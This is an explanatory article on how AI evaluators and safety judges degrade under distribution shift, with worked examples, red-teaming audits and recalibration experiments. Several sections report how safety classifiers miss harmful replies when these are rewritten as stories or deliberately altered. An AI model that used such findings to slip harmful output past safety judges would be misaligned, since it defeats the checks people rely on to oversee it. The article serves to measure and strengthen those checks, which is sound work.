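# Adapting AI evaluators to unlabelled deployment data

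## What unlabelled data can and cannot show about an evaluator

AI developers increasingly use one model, called an evaluator, to score the output of another. An evaluator may be a judge, which is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to give a verdict on an answer. It may also be a reward model, trained on human preferences to give an answer a numerical score, or a safety classifier, which flags harmful text. Evaluators are cheap and fast enough to grade millions of answers that no person will read, but they make mistakes. A judge's verdict, for example, can change with the wording of the prompt or the position in which an answer appears. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines nevertheless treat the judge's output as the truth or correct it with rules of thumb.

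An evaluator's builders first check it on development data, where each item has a trusted label. This is a verdict they accept as correct, such as a careful human rating or the result of running code against tests. They then apply the evaluator to deployment data, which differ from the development data and have no labels.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, regenerate the next reply with the model about to be released, and have GPT-5 Thinking label the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they run the same judge on real traffic and compare the two rates. For one misbehaviour, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, the forecast was 1.7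 cases per 100,000 turns and the later rate was 35.2. Both rates depend on the judge's labels, so comparing them tests the simulation but leaves the judge largely untested. If the judge missed half of all cases both before and after release, the rates could still agree, but each would be half the true rate. The researchers validated their graders but note that the graders may still be imperfect.

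The usual reason for not labelling deployment data is cost. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes fresh labels as prohibitively expensive and slow to collect, especially when the data keep changing and old labels go out of date. Labels for safety assessment also have to come from experts, who are scarce; *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that expert ratings remain the standard there. Privacy further limits which data can be labelled. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, about 1.3 million of them, and acknowledges that outside auditors have weaker access to representative data. Some misbehaviour also shows only in the model's written reasoning,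 so if future models reason less legibly, even a human reading the transcript may have no sound basis for a label.

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* advises developers to calibrate automated scoring on human feedback and to build test sets that match production traffic. This advice is sensible, but following it requires the labels that are missing here.

### Improving, correcting, estimating

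People work on this problem with different aims, which are easy to confuse. One is to make the evaluator's individual verdicts more accurate. Another is to correct an aggregate score, such as the share of answers that are acceptable, whether or not the individual verdicts improve. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, treats this correction as a statistical problem in its own right. A third is to estimate how often the evaluator is wrong. Garg and colleagues pursue only this last aim and state that they do not try to adapt the model.

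A judge's pass rate can match the true share of acceptable answers even when many of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose a judge passes 60 of 100 answers, and 10 of the passes and 10 of the fails are mistakes. The pass rate is exactly right, since 60 answers are acceptable, but a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. Knowing the judge's error rate is also not enough to determine the true share. If we knew only that the judge passed 60 answers and that 20 of its 100 verdicts were wrong, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how many of the mistakes were passes.

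Adaptation here means any change to an evaluator or its scores that is fitted using deployment data. Estimating the evaluator's error doesn't count as adaptation, because it only helps the user judge how far to trust the score.

### A judge for chat and code

The running example is a judge that grades chat replies and code, and all figures about it are invented. Its development data contain 1,000 labelled answers, of which 800 are chat replies (720 correct) and 200 are pieces of code (120 correct). The judge crudely scores every chat reply 0.9 and every piece of code 0.6, and it passes any answer that scores at least 0.75. X is the judge's input, which consists of the request and the answer. Y is the true label, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and S is the score.

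A score is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, so that, for example, 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct. This judge is perfectly calibrated on its development data, where 720 of the 800 answers it scored 0.9 are correct (90%), as are 120 of the 200 it scored 0.6 (60%). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Here it is 0.12.

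Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 720 of 840, or 86%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 80 of 160, or 50%. Youden's J is their sum minus 1, which is 0.36 for this judge. A judge no better than chance would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

AUROC does not depend on the pass mark. It is the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores would give 0.5, and this judge gets 0.68. A judge can rank answers well even if its scores are completely uncalibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that any strictly increasing change to the scores does not change AUROC. Halving every score in the example, for instance, keeps the AUROC at 0.68 but destroys the calibration.

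A classifier that fits labelled data well may still fail on answers a model writes itself. *Circe* (2026) tested two classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and predict whether its answer is correct. They had been trained by their original developers, one on labelled candidate answers to a set of test questions and the other on hallucination labels constructed automatically from Wikipedia. On answers written by Llama3-8B-Instruct, both stayed close to chance on four benchmarks, with AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. One of these benchmarks had supplied the training questions for one of the classifiers, so only the answers differed from its training data. The comparison uses one small model and comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, so it is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

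### Three kinds of shift

What goes wrong in deployment depends on what has changed since development. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, users of the chat-and-code service might start asking for more code, while a given piece of code is as likely to be correct as before.

Under label shift, the frequency of each true label changes, but P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs with each label, stays the same. This happens, for example, when the model that writes the answers gets worse and produces more wrong answers, while the kinds of wrong answers and the kinds of correct answers stay the same.

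Under conditional shift, the relation between input and true label changes. For example, when a programming library removes a function, code that calls it stops working, so the same answer to the same request goes from correct to incorrect.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too. If wrong answers become more common everywhere, for example, any given piece of code is more likely to be wrong. The new label frequencies fully account for that change, so anyone who knows them can calculate it. Under conditional shift, knowing the label frequencies is not enough to calculate the change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that covariate shift and label shift can also overlap. For instance, when the input fully determines the label, the same change can satisfy both definitions.

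### The limit

A team with unlimited labelled data from development and unlimited unlabelled data from deployment would know the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in development and the exact distribution of inputs in deployment. Garg and colleagues prove that the team could then work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in deployment if, and only if, the team's assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y | X) for the deployment data.

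One half of the proof is short. If only one set of label probabilities is possible, averaging the classifier's chance of error over the deployment inputs gives its error.

For the other half, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities fit everything the team knows. Let p(x) be the probability of label 1 under the first and p′(x) the probability under the second. Suppose also that a classifier outputs 0 wherever p is larger than p′ and 1 wherever p is smaller. On each of those inputs it is more likely to be wrong under p than under p′, so its overall error is higher under p by the average of |p − p′| over the deployment inputs. The team has the same data in both cases, so it cannot determine from them which error is the real one.

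The theorem is about arbitrary classifiers. For one particular judge, a weaker assumption may be enough to estimate its accuracy. Methods can therefore make assumptions about the judge instead of the shift, but none can work under every shift. Garg and colleagues' own method, for example, predicts accuracy from the share of confident outputs.

Afrin and Shihab give a simple version of the limit. Suppose the deployment data contain only one kind of code answer, repeated any number of times and always scored 0.6. A quarter of these answers are correct in world A, and three quarters are correct in world B. Both worlds have the same labelled development data and the same unlabelled deployment data, so any procedure returns the same estimate q of the probability that such an answer is correct. Its error is |q − 1/4| in world A and |q − 3/4| in world B. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at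 least one of them is 1/4 or more. Choosing q = 1/2 makes the larger error as small as possible, and it is still off by 1/4 in both worlds.

Randomizing the procedure does not reduce its average error, because the random choices have the same probabilities in both worlds. More unlabelled data does not help either. Values more extreme than 1/4 and 3/4 give a larger guaranteed error. If no answer is correct in one world and every answer is correct in the other, the same argument gives a guaranteed error of 1/2.

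The same problem arises wherever inputs look alike and their labels are hidden, not only when a single input repeats. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for ordinary, varied inputs. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. They construct two deployments with the same input distribution, but a certain class occurs in some region of the inputs in only one of them. Without deployment labels, a rule that must be reliable for every class in both deployments has to return needlessly large sets in one of them. More unlabelled inputs give a better estimate of the input distribution, but they cannot show which deployment they came from.

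### One set of data, two explanations

Even if conditional shift is ruled out, unlabelled data cannot always distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the input is one number and the development inputs form a mixture of two bell curves, one for each label, with weights α and 1 − α. In deployment the weights are β and 1 − β. The same unlabelled data could result from label shift, in which each curve still belongs to its label but the labels have changed in frequency, or from covariate shift, in which the label probabilities at each point are unchanged and only the distribution of inputs has moved.

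For the chat-and-code judge, the estimated share of wrong answers depends on the type of shift. Suppose code rises from 20% to 30% of the answers in deployment. If this is covariate shift, chat replies are still 90% correct and code is still 60% correct, so 19% of all answers are wrong. If it is label shift, code still makes up half of the wrong answers and one seventh of the correct ones, as it did in development. For code to make up 30% of all answers, 44% of the answers must now be wrong, since 0.44 × 1/2 + 0.56 × 1/7 = 0.30.

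| | Development | Deployment under covariate shift | Deployment under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code among all answers | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers | 16% | 19% | 44% |
| Wrong verdicts | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Correct among answers scored 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 69% |
| Correct among answers scored 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 27% |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 78% | 86% |
| Specificity | 50% | 63% | 50% |

The judge passes 70% of the deployment answers in both cases, but 10% of those passed answers are wrong under one explanation and 31% under the other. That is a very large difference for a safety decision, and the unlabelled data cannot show which explanation is correct. If conditional shift is also possible, the share of wrong answers could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

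Which measures remain valid also depends on the type of shift. Label shift leaves the judge's sensitivity and specificity unchanged but makes its scores miscalibrated. Covariate shift does the opposite in this example, but calibration holds only because the judge's score contains all the information the input provides about the label. A coarser score can become miscalibrated under covariate shift as well.

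Garg and colleagues state that in their example the two explanations imply different errors for every classifier. This is slightly too strong, because the last line of their derivation has a sign error. With the sign corrected, the difference between the two errors is (α − β)(O₁ − O₀), where O₁ and O₀ are the overlap of the two curves in the regions where the classifier outputs 1 and 0. The overlap is the product of the two curves divided by the development density, added up over the region. A classifier that splits the overlap evenly between the two regions therefore has the same error under both explanations. A cut-off halfway between the curves does this when the two labels are equally common in development. The argument still holds, because the errors differ for most classifiers.

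### Assumptions that the data can only contradict

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption about the shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) describes a check that estimates the new label frequencies assuming label shift, reweights the development data to match them, and compares the reweighted inputs with the deployment inputs. A clear mismatch is evidence against label shift. If code had risen to 60% of the answers in the example, label shift alone could not explain the rise, because it could bring code to only 50% even if every answer were wrong. At 30%, the check finds no mismatch, even if the true cause is covariate shift.

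The covariate shift assumption is harder to disprove. If every kind of deployment input also occurred in development, any mix of inputs is compatible with unchanged label probabilities for a given input. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) lists some partial tests but concludes that nobody can verify assumptions of either kind without labels from deployment. It adds that adapting under a false assumption carries a real risk of making performance worse.

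An evaluator's performance can also change when the inputs show no visible change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, point out that if the inputs look exactly as before, the natural estimate is that performance has not changed, even though the labels may have changed arbitrarily. The dropped library function is an example. Chen and colleagues add that practitioners often do not know which kind of shift they face, and that inputs and labels can shift together. They propose assuming sparse joint shift, in which the label and a few input features may change in distribution, but the distribution of the remaining features given those stays the same. Under a further condition on the remaining features, unlabelled data then determine the evaluator's performance. This approach handles a wider range of shifts, but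 it still depends on an assumption, as the others do.

When the evaluator is a judge, the assumption is often about the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that a judge's verdict depends only on the true label and that this relationship is the same in both data sets. It warns that correction can fail if the error rates change. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses judge verdicts to compare two systems and treats the comparison as label shift, which is valid only if the judge is equally accurate on both systems' outputs. The chat-and-code judge would violate both assumptions. It passes every wrong chat reply and fails every wrong piece of code, so its overall specificity is 50% or 63% depending on how much of the data is code.

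Every method that uses no deployment labels needs a link of this sort between development and deployment. Unlabelled data can be consistent with the link but cannot establish it, so evidence for it has to come from knowledge of how the deployment data arose or from at least some trusted labels.

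## Safety judges applied to outputs unlike those they were tested on

Safety judges often score replies unlike those their builders checked them on. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model comply with harmful requests, and a judge decides for each reply whether they succeeded. The share of successes is the attack success rate. The replies differ from those used to check the judge because attacks change how replies read, each model has its own way of writing, and every test has its own mix of topics.

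In this section, a positive is a harmful reply. The false negative rate is the share of harmful replies the judge misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless replies it flags. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful.

A safety judge can look very good on familiar data. HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, comes with a classifier that its developers fine-tuned to flag harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared this classifier with human verdicts on 596 replies from HarmBench's own validation set. The classifier found 97.4% of the harmful replies, with a precision of 83.5%. Three general chat models prompted to do the same job found between 6% and 65%. A team relying on these figures might well choose the classifier, at least if it worried more about missed harms than false alarms.

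### An audit with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit in the ICML 2026 conference programme, tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on replies to attacks. The auditors put 100 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-1B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen-3-32B, all open-weight models. They sent some requests unchanged (direct prompting) and others through attack methods including best-of-N, GCG and GCG-R. Human raters then scored 6,642 replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), with at least 105 for each pairing of attack and model.

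The auditors distinguish three ways these replies can differ from a judge's development data. Under attack shift, the attack distorts the reply's text. Under model shift, a judge checked on one model's replies is used to score another's. Under topic shift, which the auditors call data shift, the mix of harms changes, and some harms may be harder to recognise than others, as in their example of subtle propaganda compared with explicit violence.

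All three can be cases of covariate shift, and they hurt a judge when replies that it gets wrong become more common.

The auditors measured accuracy on 2,746 replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones from each pairing of attack and model, so guessing would score 50%. Many judges scored close to that. On replies to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the larger Gemma. Because the labels are balanced, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1, or −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma.

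Replies obtained by direct prompting were among the hardest to judge when they came from Llama-3.1-8B, but considerably easier when they came from the larger Gemma. The effect of an attack on a judge therefore depends on the model under attack, so a team can't assume that an effect measured on one model will hold for another. The overall finding rests on far more data than the figures for single pairings of attack and model, which are rough. If 22% of the 105 replies in a pairing were harmful, about 46 replies would remain after balancing, and an accuracy measured on 46 replies has a standard error of about 7 points.

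Moving the cut-off does not make the judges reliable. JailJudge, another of the four, ranked replies from Llama-3.1-8B close to randomly, with AUROC ranging from 0.48 under GCG-R to 0.64 under GCG, so no cut-off would work well.

Accuracy also varied between harm categories and between individual requests. When the auditors kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. Some of this gain is probably luck, because the auditors chose the 41 requests using the same labels they used to measure the improvement. The results for harm categories are harder to interpret than the others because the auditors balanced the sample by attack and model, but not by category. A judge that flags nearly everything will look accurate in any category where most replies are harmful.

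### Which replies received labels

The auditors' human raters labelled only replies that StrongReject, an automated judge, had already flagged. Their labels therefore provide little evidence about harmful replies that StrongReject missed, such as those where an attack produced harm in a form the judge does not recognise.

The filter also removed many refusals, which are usually the easiest replies to judge. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 800 are plain refusals that the judge always correctly marks safe and 200 look like compliance, where the judge is right half the time. Its accuracy is 90% on all the replies and 50% on the 200 left after filtering. A judge with near-chance accuracy in the audit could therefore be much more accurate on ordinary red-teaming data. It could still misestimate the attack success rate, which depends mostly on the replies that look like compliance.

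The audit reports 1,437 harmful replies among 6,642, or 22%, but it appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. The ratings support the lower figure for harm, because the number of replies falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. One passage also gives the total as 6,442, while the abstract in the ICML listing gives 6,642.

StrongReject had classed every labelled reply as a success, so swapping the percentages makes it seem that 78% of these successes were real, when 22% were. The 22% is specific to this sample, because the auditors decided how many replies to label for each model and attack.

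### From wrong verdicts to wrong success rates

Red-teamers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies it produced, so the chance of a false success grows with the number of replies. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, independently of one another, an attack that produces 50 harmless replies has a 92% chance of counting as a success, compared with 5% for an attack that produces one. False positives therefore inflate measured success rates most for methods that sample many replies, such as best-of-N.

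The auditors corrected for this by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, which made several attacks look much weaker. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more generally that attack success rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from comparing them. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that changing the evaluator can significantly alter the success rate even when the attacks and the model's outputs stay the same.

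Multiplying the flagged count by the judge's precision removes false positives but does not add back the harmful replies that the judge missed. If a judge flags 60 of 100 replies with a precision of 30%, the corrected count is 18. If 4 of the 40 unflagged replies are also harmful, the true count is 22. The corrected rate is therefore a lower bound, provided that the precision is right. The auditors could count missed harms only among replies that StrongReject had flagged. Measuring precision also requires labels. A team that instead corrects with error rates measured in development, as a later section describes, has to assume that those rates still hold under attack.

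The auditors also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of five was harmful. In practice, the judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misreads a whole topic can flag five harmless replies for the same reason.

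### Changing only the style

In the audit, the content of the replies changes along with their form, so it is hard to tell which misleads the judges. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) kept the content fixed by having a language model rewrite 100 labelled replies, half of them harmful, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human annotators then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the originals. The new labels matched the old ones for 99% of the news reports and for all of the lists and stories.

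Since the true labels hardly changed, the table below shows almost purely the effect of style on the judges.

| Judge | Missed harms, original | Missed harms, list | Missed harms, news | Missed harms, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
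| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful replies in the story style, up from 6 in the original replies, so its false negative rate rose from 12% to 36%. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies, but it missed 6 harmful replies in the story style, up from 1. (The text of the paper gives the rise in WildGuard's false negative rate as 0.12, but that is the new rate; the rise is 0.10.) LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer harmful replies in the story style but raised more false alarms. The list style made all four judges slightly more accurate.

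With only 50 harmful replies, one reply moves the false negative rate by 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The large differences are harder to dismiss because Eiras and colleagues compared the same replies before and after rewriting. These styles were not designed to deceive a judge, but when the researchers altered the outputs to do so, WildGuard missed every harmful reply.

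A team can repeat this kind of test on its own judge using labels it already has, since careful rewriting preserves them. A later section treats this test as a routine check. The result also contradicts the label shift assumption, because the label frequencies stayed the same while the appearance of both harmful and harmless replies changed, and the judges' error rates changed with it.

### Newer answers and new questions

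Even without any attack, the models that a judge scores are replaced by newer ones every few months. Singh, Xu and colleagues measured how this affects judges outside safety, on questions with known answers, in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026). Their main figures come from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The judge sees a problem and two solutions by the same model, one correct and one wrong, and must pick the better one.

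The researchers split the models that write the solutions into a weaker group, whose models solved 17% to 26% of the problems at the first attempt, and a stronger group, whose models solved 42% to 50%. They treat the weaker models as older and the stronger ones as newer. This is only roughly true, since Ministral-8B in the weaker group came out a month after Qwen-2.5-7B in the stronger one, so the experiment is as much about ability as about age.

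The researchers fine-tuned three language models as judges, using three training methods for each: imitating good verdicts, DPO (which contrasts good verdicts with bad ones), and a combination of the two. This produced nine judges trained on older answers and nine trained on newer answers. The table shows differences in accuracy in percentage points, using a measure that accounts for a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position. Each row's average is calculated from its nine published values.

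| Comparison | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on older answers: its accuracy on newer answers minus that on older ones | −6.2 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| Accuracy on newer answers: judge trained on newer answers minus judge trained on older ones | +0.3 | +4.1 | +7.6 |
| Accuracy on older answers: judge trained on newer answers minus judge trained on older ones | −3.3 | −1.1 | +2.1 |
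| Judge trained on newer answers: its accuracy on older answers minus that on newer ones | −3.4 | −1.6 | +1.9 |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. The drop in the first row comes mainly from the mismatch between training and use, rather than from newer answers being harder to judge. On average, judges trained and tested on newer answers were about half a point more accurate than judges trained and tested on older ones.

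The losses are far smaller than those in the safety studies, but the task is much more controlled. Each pair contains exactly one correct answer, and all the models date from June 2024 to March 2025. The figures don't show how well the same judges would do on the far stronger models of late 2026.

New questions cause a separate drop in judges' performance. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Singh and colleagues kept the answering models the same and tested judges on new answers, both to problems from their training data and to problems they had never seen. Nearly every judge did worse on the unseen problems. Judges trained by imitation usually had the smallest drop, and within each training method the largest judge, Mistral-24B, had the biggest. A team that tests its judge on new answers to familiar questions would therefore overestimate how well it handles new questions, whichever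 model wrote the answers. The figures in the table above all come from unseen problems, so they do not show this drop.

Retraining recovered much of the performance lost on newer answers, and continual training often did nearly as well. For continual training, the researchers took a judge trained on older answers and trained it further on newer ones, using only DPO. All three judges then handled the move from older to newer answers better. For Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, a judge trained only on newer answers had almost no remaining advantage over the continually trained judge on those answers. On older answers, continual training beat training only on newer ones for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-24B but not for Ministral-8B.

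Both remedies need labels for the newer answers. In mathematics, a program can easily produce these by comparing each solution with the known result. Harmful replies usually have no reference answer, so a safety team needs people to label new replies before it can update its judge this way.

### What the scores look like without labels

Without human raters, the red-teaming in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would still have produced a success rate for each attack and a ranking of the attacks. Comparing several judges' verdicts would not reliably have exposed the judges' errors. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous but mostly wrong. Three of them were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time overall, but only 23%, 17% and 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, each judge's accuracy on those replies would have been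 about the same as its overall accuracy.

In the style experiment, the published error rates imply that the HarmBench classifier flagged 55% of the original replies and 39% of the stories. Someone who saw only these two numbers would probably conclude that the model had become safer, although half the replies were harmful in both cases. In the news style, the classifier missed twice as many harmful replies as before, but the extra misses nearly cancelled out the false alarms, so it flagged 48%, which is closer to the true 50% than its original figure.

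Errors by the mathematics judges would have been even harder to notice. A judge that compares two answers picks a winner for every pair, whether it is right 90% of the time or 50%, so its output contains no pass rate that could look suspicious. The team could show it each pair in both orders and count how often its verdict changes. That would catch verdicts that depend on position, but not cases where the judge picks the same wrong answer both times.

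## Reweighting and recalibrating judge scores across eight tasks

Retraining a judge on newer answers requires labels for those answers. A team without them can still try to make better use of its development labels, either by giving more weight to the development items that resemble deployment data (importance weighting) or by transforming the judge's scores so that they work better as probabilities (recalibration).

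### Weighting the development data

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 95% of chat replies and 70% of code answers. These figures are again invented, and this judge is better than the one in the first section. The development data is 80% chat and 20% code, so the judge's accuracy on it is 90%. In deployment, 30% of the answers are chat replies and 70% are code.

To estimate the judge's accuracy in deployment, the team pools inputs from both data sets and trains a classifier to predict which set each input came from. Training it requires no correctness labels. If the pool has the same number of inputs from each set, a good classifier gives a piece of code a probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78%, of coming from deployment. For a chat reply, the probability is 27%.

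The team then turns each probability c into a weight, c/(1 − c), which is 3.5 for code and 0.375 for chat. Each weight equals the type's share in deployment divided by its share in development (0.7/0.2 for code and 0.3/0.8 for chat). If the pool is unbalanced, the team also multiplies each weight by the number of development inputs and divides it by the number of deployment inputs.

Finally, the team averages the judge's results on the labelled development data using these weights. Chat now counts for 0.8 × 0.375 = 30% of the total and code for 0.2 × 3.5 = 70%, so the estimated accuracy is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%.

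Afrin and Shihab prove that under covariate shift, such a weighted average gives the correct deployment value for any measure of loss, including the Brier score. The weights must be exact, and every kind of deployment input must also occur in development. The result holds because an input's frequency in development times its weight equals its frequency in deployment.

Now suppose a library change has also reduced the judge's accuracy on code to 50%. The true accuracy in deployment is then 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50% = 63.5%. The classifier uses only inputs, so the weights stay the same and the estimate is still 77.5%.

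Weighting also reduces precision, because a few items count for a lot. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of items when all weights are equal. With 800 chat replies and 200 pieces of code, the effective sample size is 390, so the weighted estimate is roughly as precise as one from 390 equally weighted answers.

### Transforming the scores

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a score, ln(s/(1 − s)), by a temperature T and converts the result back into a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), 0.1 becomes 0.25, and 0.5 does not change. A temperature above 1 therefore moves an overconfident judge's scores closer to 0.5.

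Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a and then adds b, so it can also move all the scores up or down. For example, with a = 1 and b = −ln 3, the odds fall to a third, so a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. The team chooses T, or a and b, to minimise log loss on labelled data, and can apply importance weights to that data. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Two more flexible methods are beta calibration, which has three parameters, and isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing function.

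The expectation-maximisation (EM) correction adapts calibrated scores using only unlabelled deployment data, but it assumes label shift. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes this shift with one weight per label, the label's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in development. If correct answers become rarer, the odds that an answer is correct fall by the same factor for every answer. The team doesn't know the new share of correct answers, so it starts with the share in development. It averages the scores over the deployment data to re-estimate the share, adjusts every score to match, and repeats both steps until the estimate settles.

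For the chat-and-code judge in the first section, 84% of the development answers were correct, and the scores were 0.9 for chat and 0.6 for code. When code rises from 20% to 30% of the answers, the first average is 81%, the second is 78%, and the estimate settles at 56%. That final estimate is correct if the cause is label shift. If the cause is covariate shift, the correct figure is 81%, so every step after the first average makes the estimate worse.

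EM also depends on good calibration. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) compared it with two other ways of estimating the new label frequencies. EM tended to do worse than both on uncalibrated classifiers, but it did best after a form of temperature scaling with an adjustable term for each class.

### 1,176 transfers between tasks

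Afrin and Shihab tested these methods on eight tasks: mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), questions about a passage (SQuAD), two sets of yes/no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA), code (HumanEval), summaries (SAMSum) and questions that invite false answers (TruthfulQA). A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 40 questions for each task. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and scored the model's answer for correctness from 0 to 1.

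In each transfer, one task serves as the development task and another as the deployment task. The researchers fitted each method on 24 labelled development items and measured its Brier score on 24 deployment items. They reserved the other 16 deployment items for methods that use deployment data, with or without labels.

Eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters gave 448 transfers, four with 7 to 9 billion gave another 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 56. The researchers then repeated the first 448 using answers from a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

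The table shows the change in Brier score compared with the judge's original scores, averaged over 448 transfers for each answering model. Negative changes are improvements. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the method made the Brier score worse.

| Method | Brier change, Qwen answers (95% interval) | Harm rate | Brier change, Llama answers | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
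| Platt scaling | −0.052 (−0.149 to +0.005) | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Beta calibration | −0.046 (−0.143 to +0.011) | 34% | −0.051 | 25% |
| Isotonic regression | −0.078 (−0.198 to −0.009) | 33% | −0.113 | 22% |
| Temperature scaling on the seven other tasks | −0.163 (−0.245 to −0.090) | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | −0.052 (−0.153 to +0.007) | 34% | −0.067 | 23% |
| EM correction | +0.023 (−0.050 to +0.088) | 49% | +0.043 | 59% |
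| Temperature scaling on 16 deployment labels | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |
| Platt scaling on 16 deployment labels | −0.136 (−0.227 to −0.056) | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |

The intervals are wide because the transfers reuse the same eight judges and eight tasks, so 448 transfers contain much less information than 448 independent experiments would.

The improvements look large mainly because the original scores were poor. Their average Brier score with the Qwen answers was 0.414, whereas a judge that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. Temperature scaling brings the average to 0.267, and the best method reaches 0.243. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from making overconfident scores less extreme. A high enough temperature pushes every score close to 0.5, which guarantees a Brier score near 0.25 regardless of how accurate the judge is.

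Platt scaling is riskier because it can carry over the development task's share of correct answers. In 20% of the fits, the slope a was below 0.01, so every answer received nearly the same probability, close to the share of correct answers in the development sample. If 90% of answers are correct in development but only 10% in deployment, assigning every answer a probability of 0.9 gives a Brier score of 0.73 in deployment.

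Sixteen deployment labels were enough to fit a single temperature well. That temperature performed slightly better than one fitted on 168 labels from the seven other tasks, and it harmed about half as many transfers. The difference in harm rates is uncertain, however, because their intervals overlap (0% to 24% and 3% to 37%). When the researchers repeated the analysis with ten different splits of the data, temperature scaling on deployment labels was always the best method or tied for best.

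Better judges had less to gain from recalibration. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a Brier score of 0.299, and Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened it by 0.018 on average, with a harm rate of 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and the same method worsened its score by 0.052. Platt scaling fitted on 16 deployment labels still improved the score, by 0.118 for the four judges and 0.052 for Claude. Claude was the only frontier judge, so the trend is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to recalibrate a strong judge with another task's labels by default.

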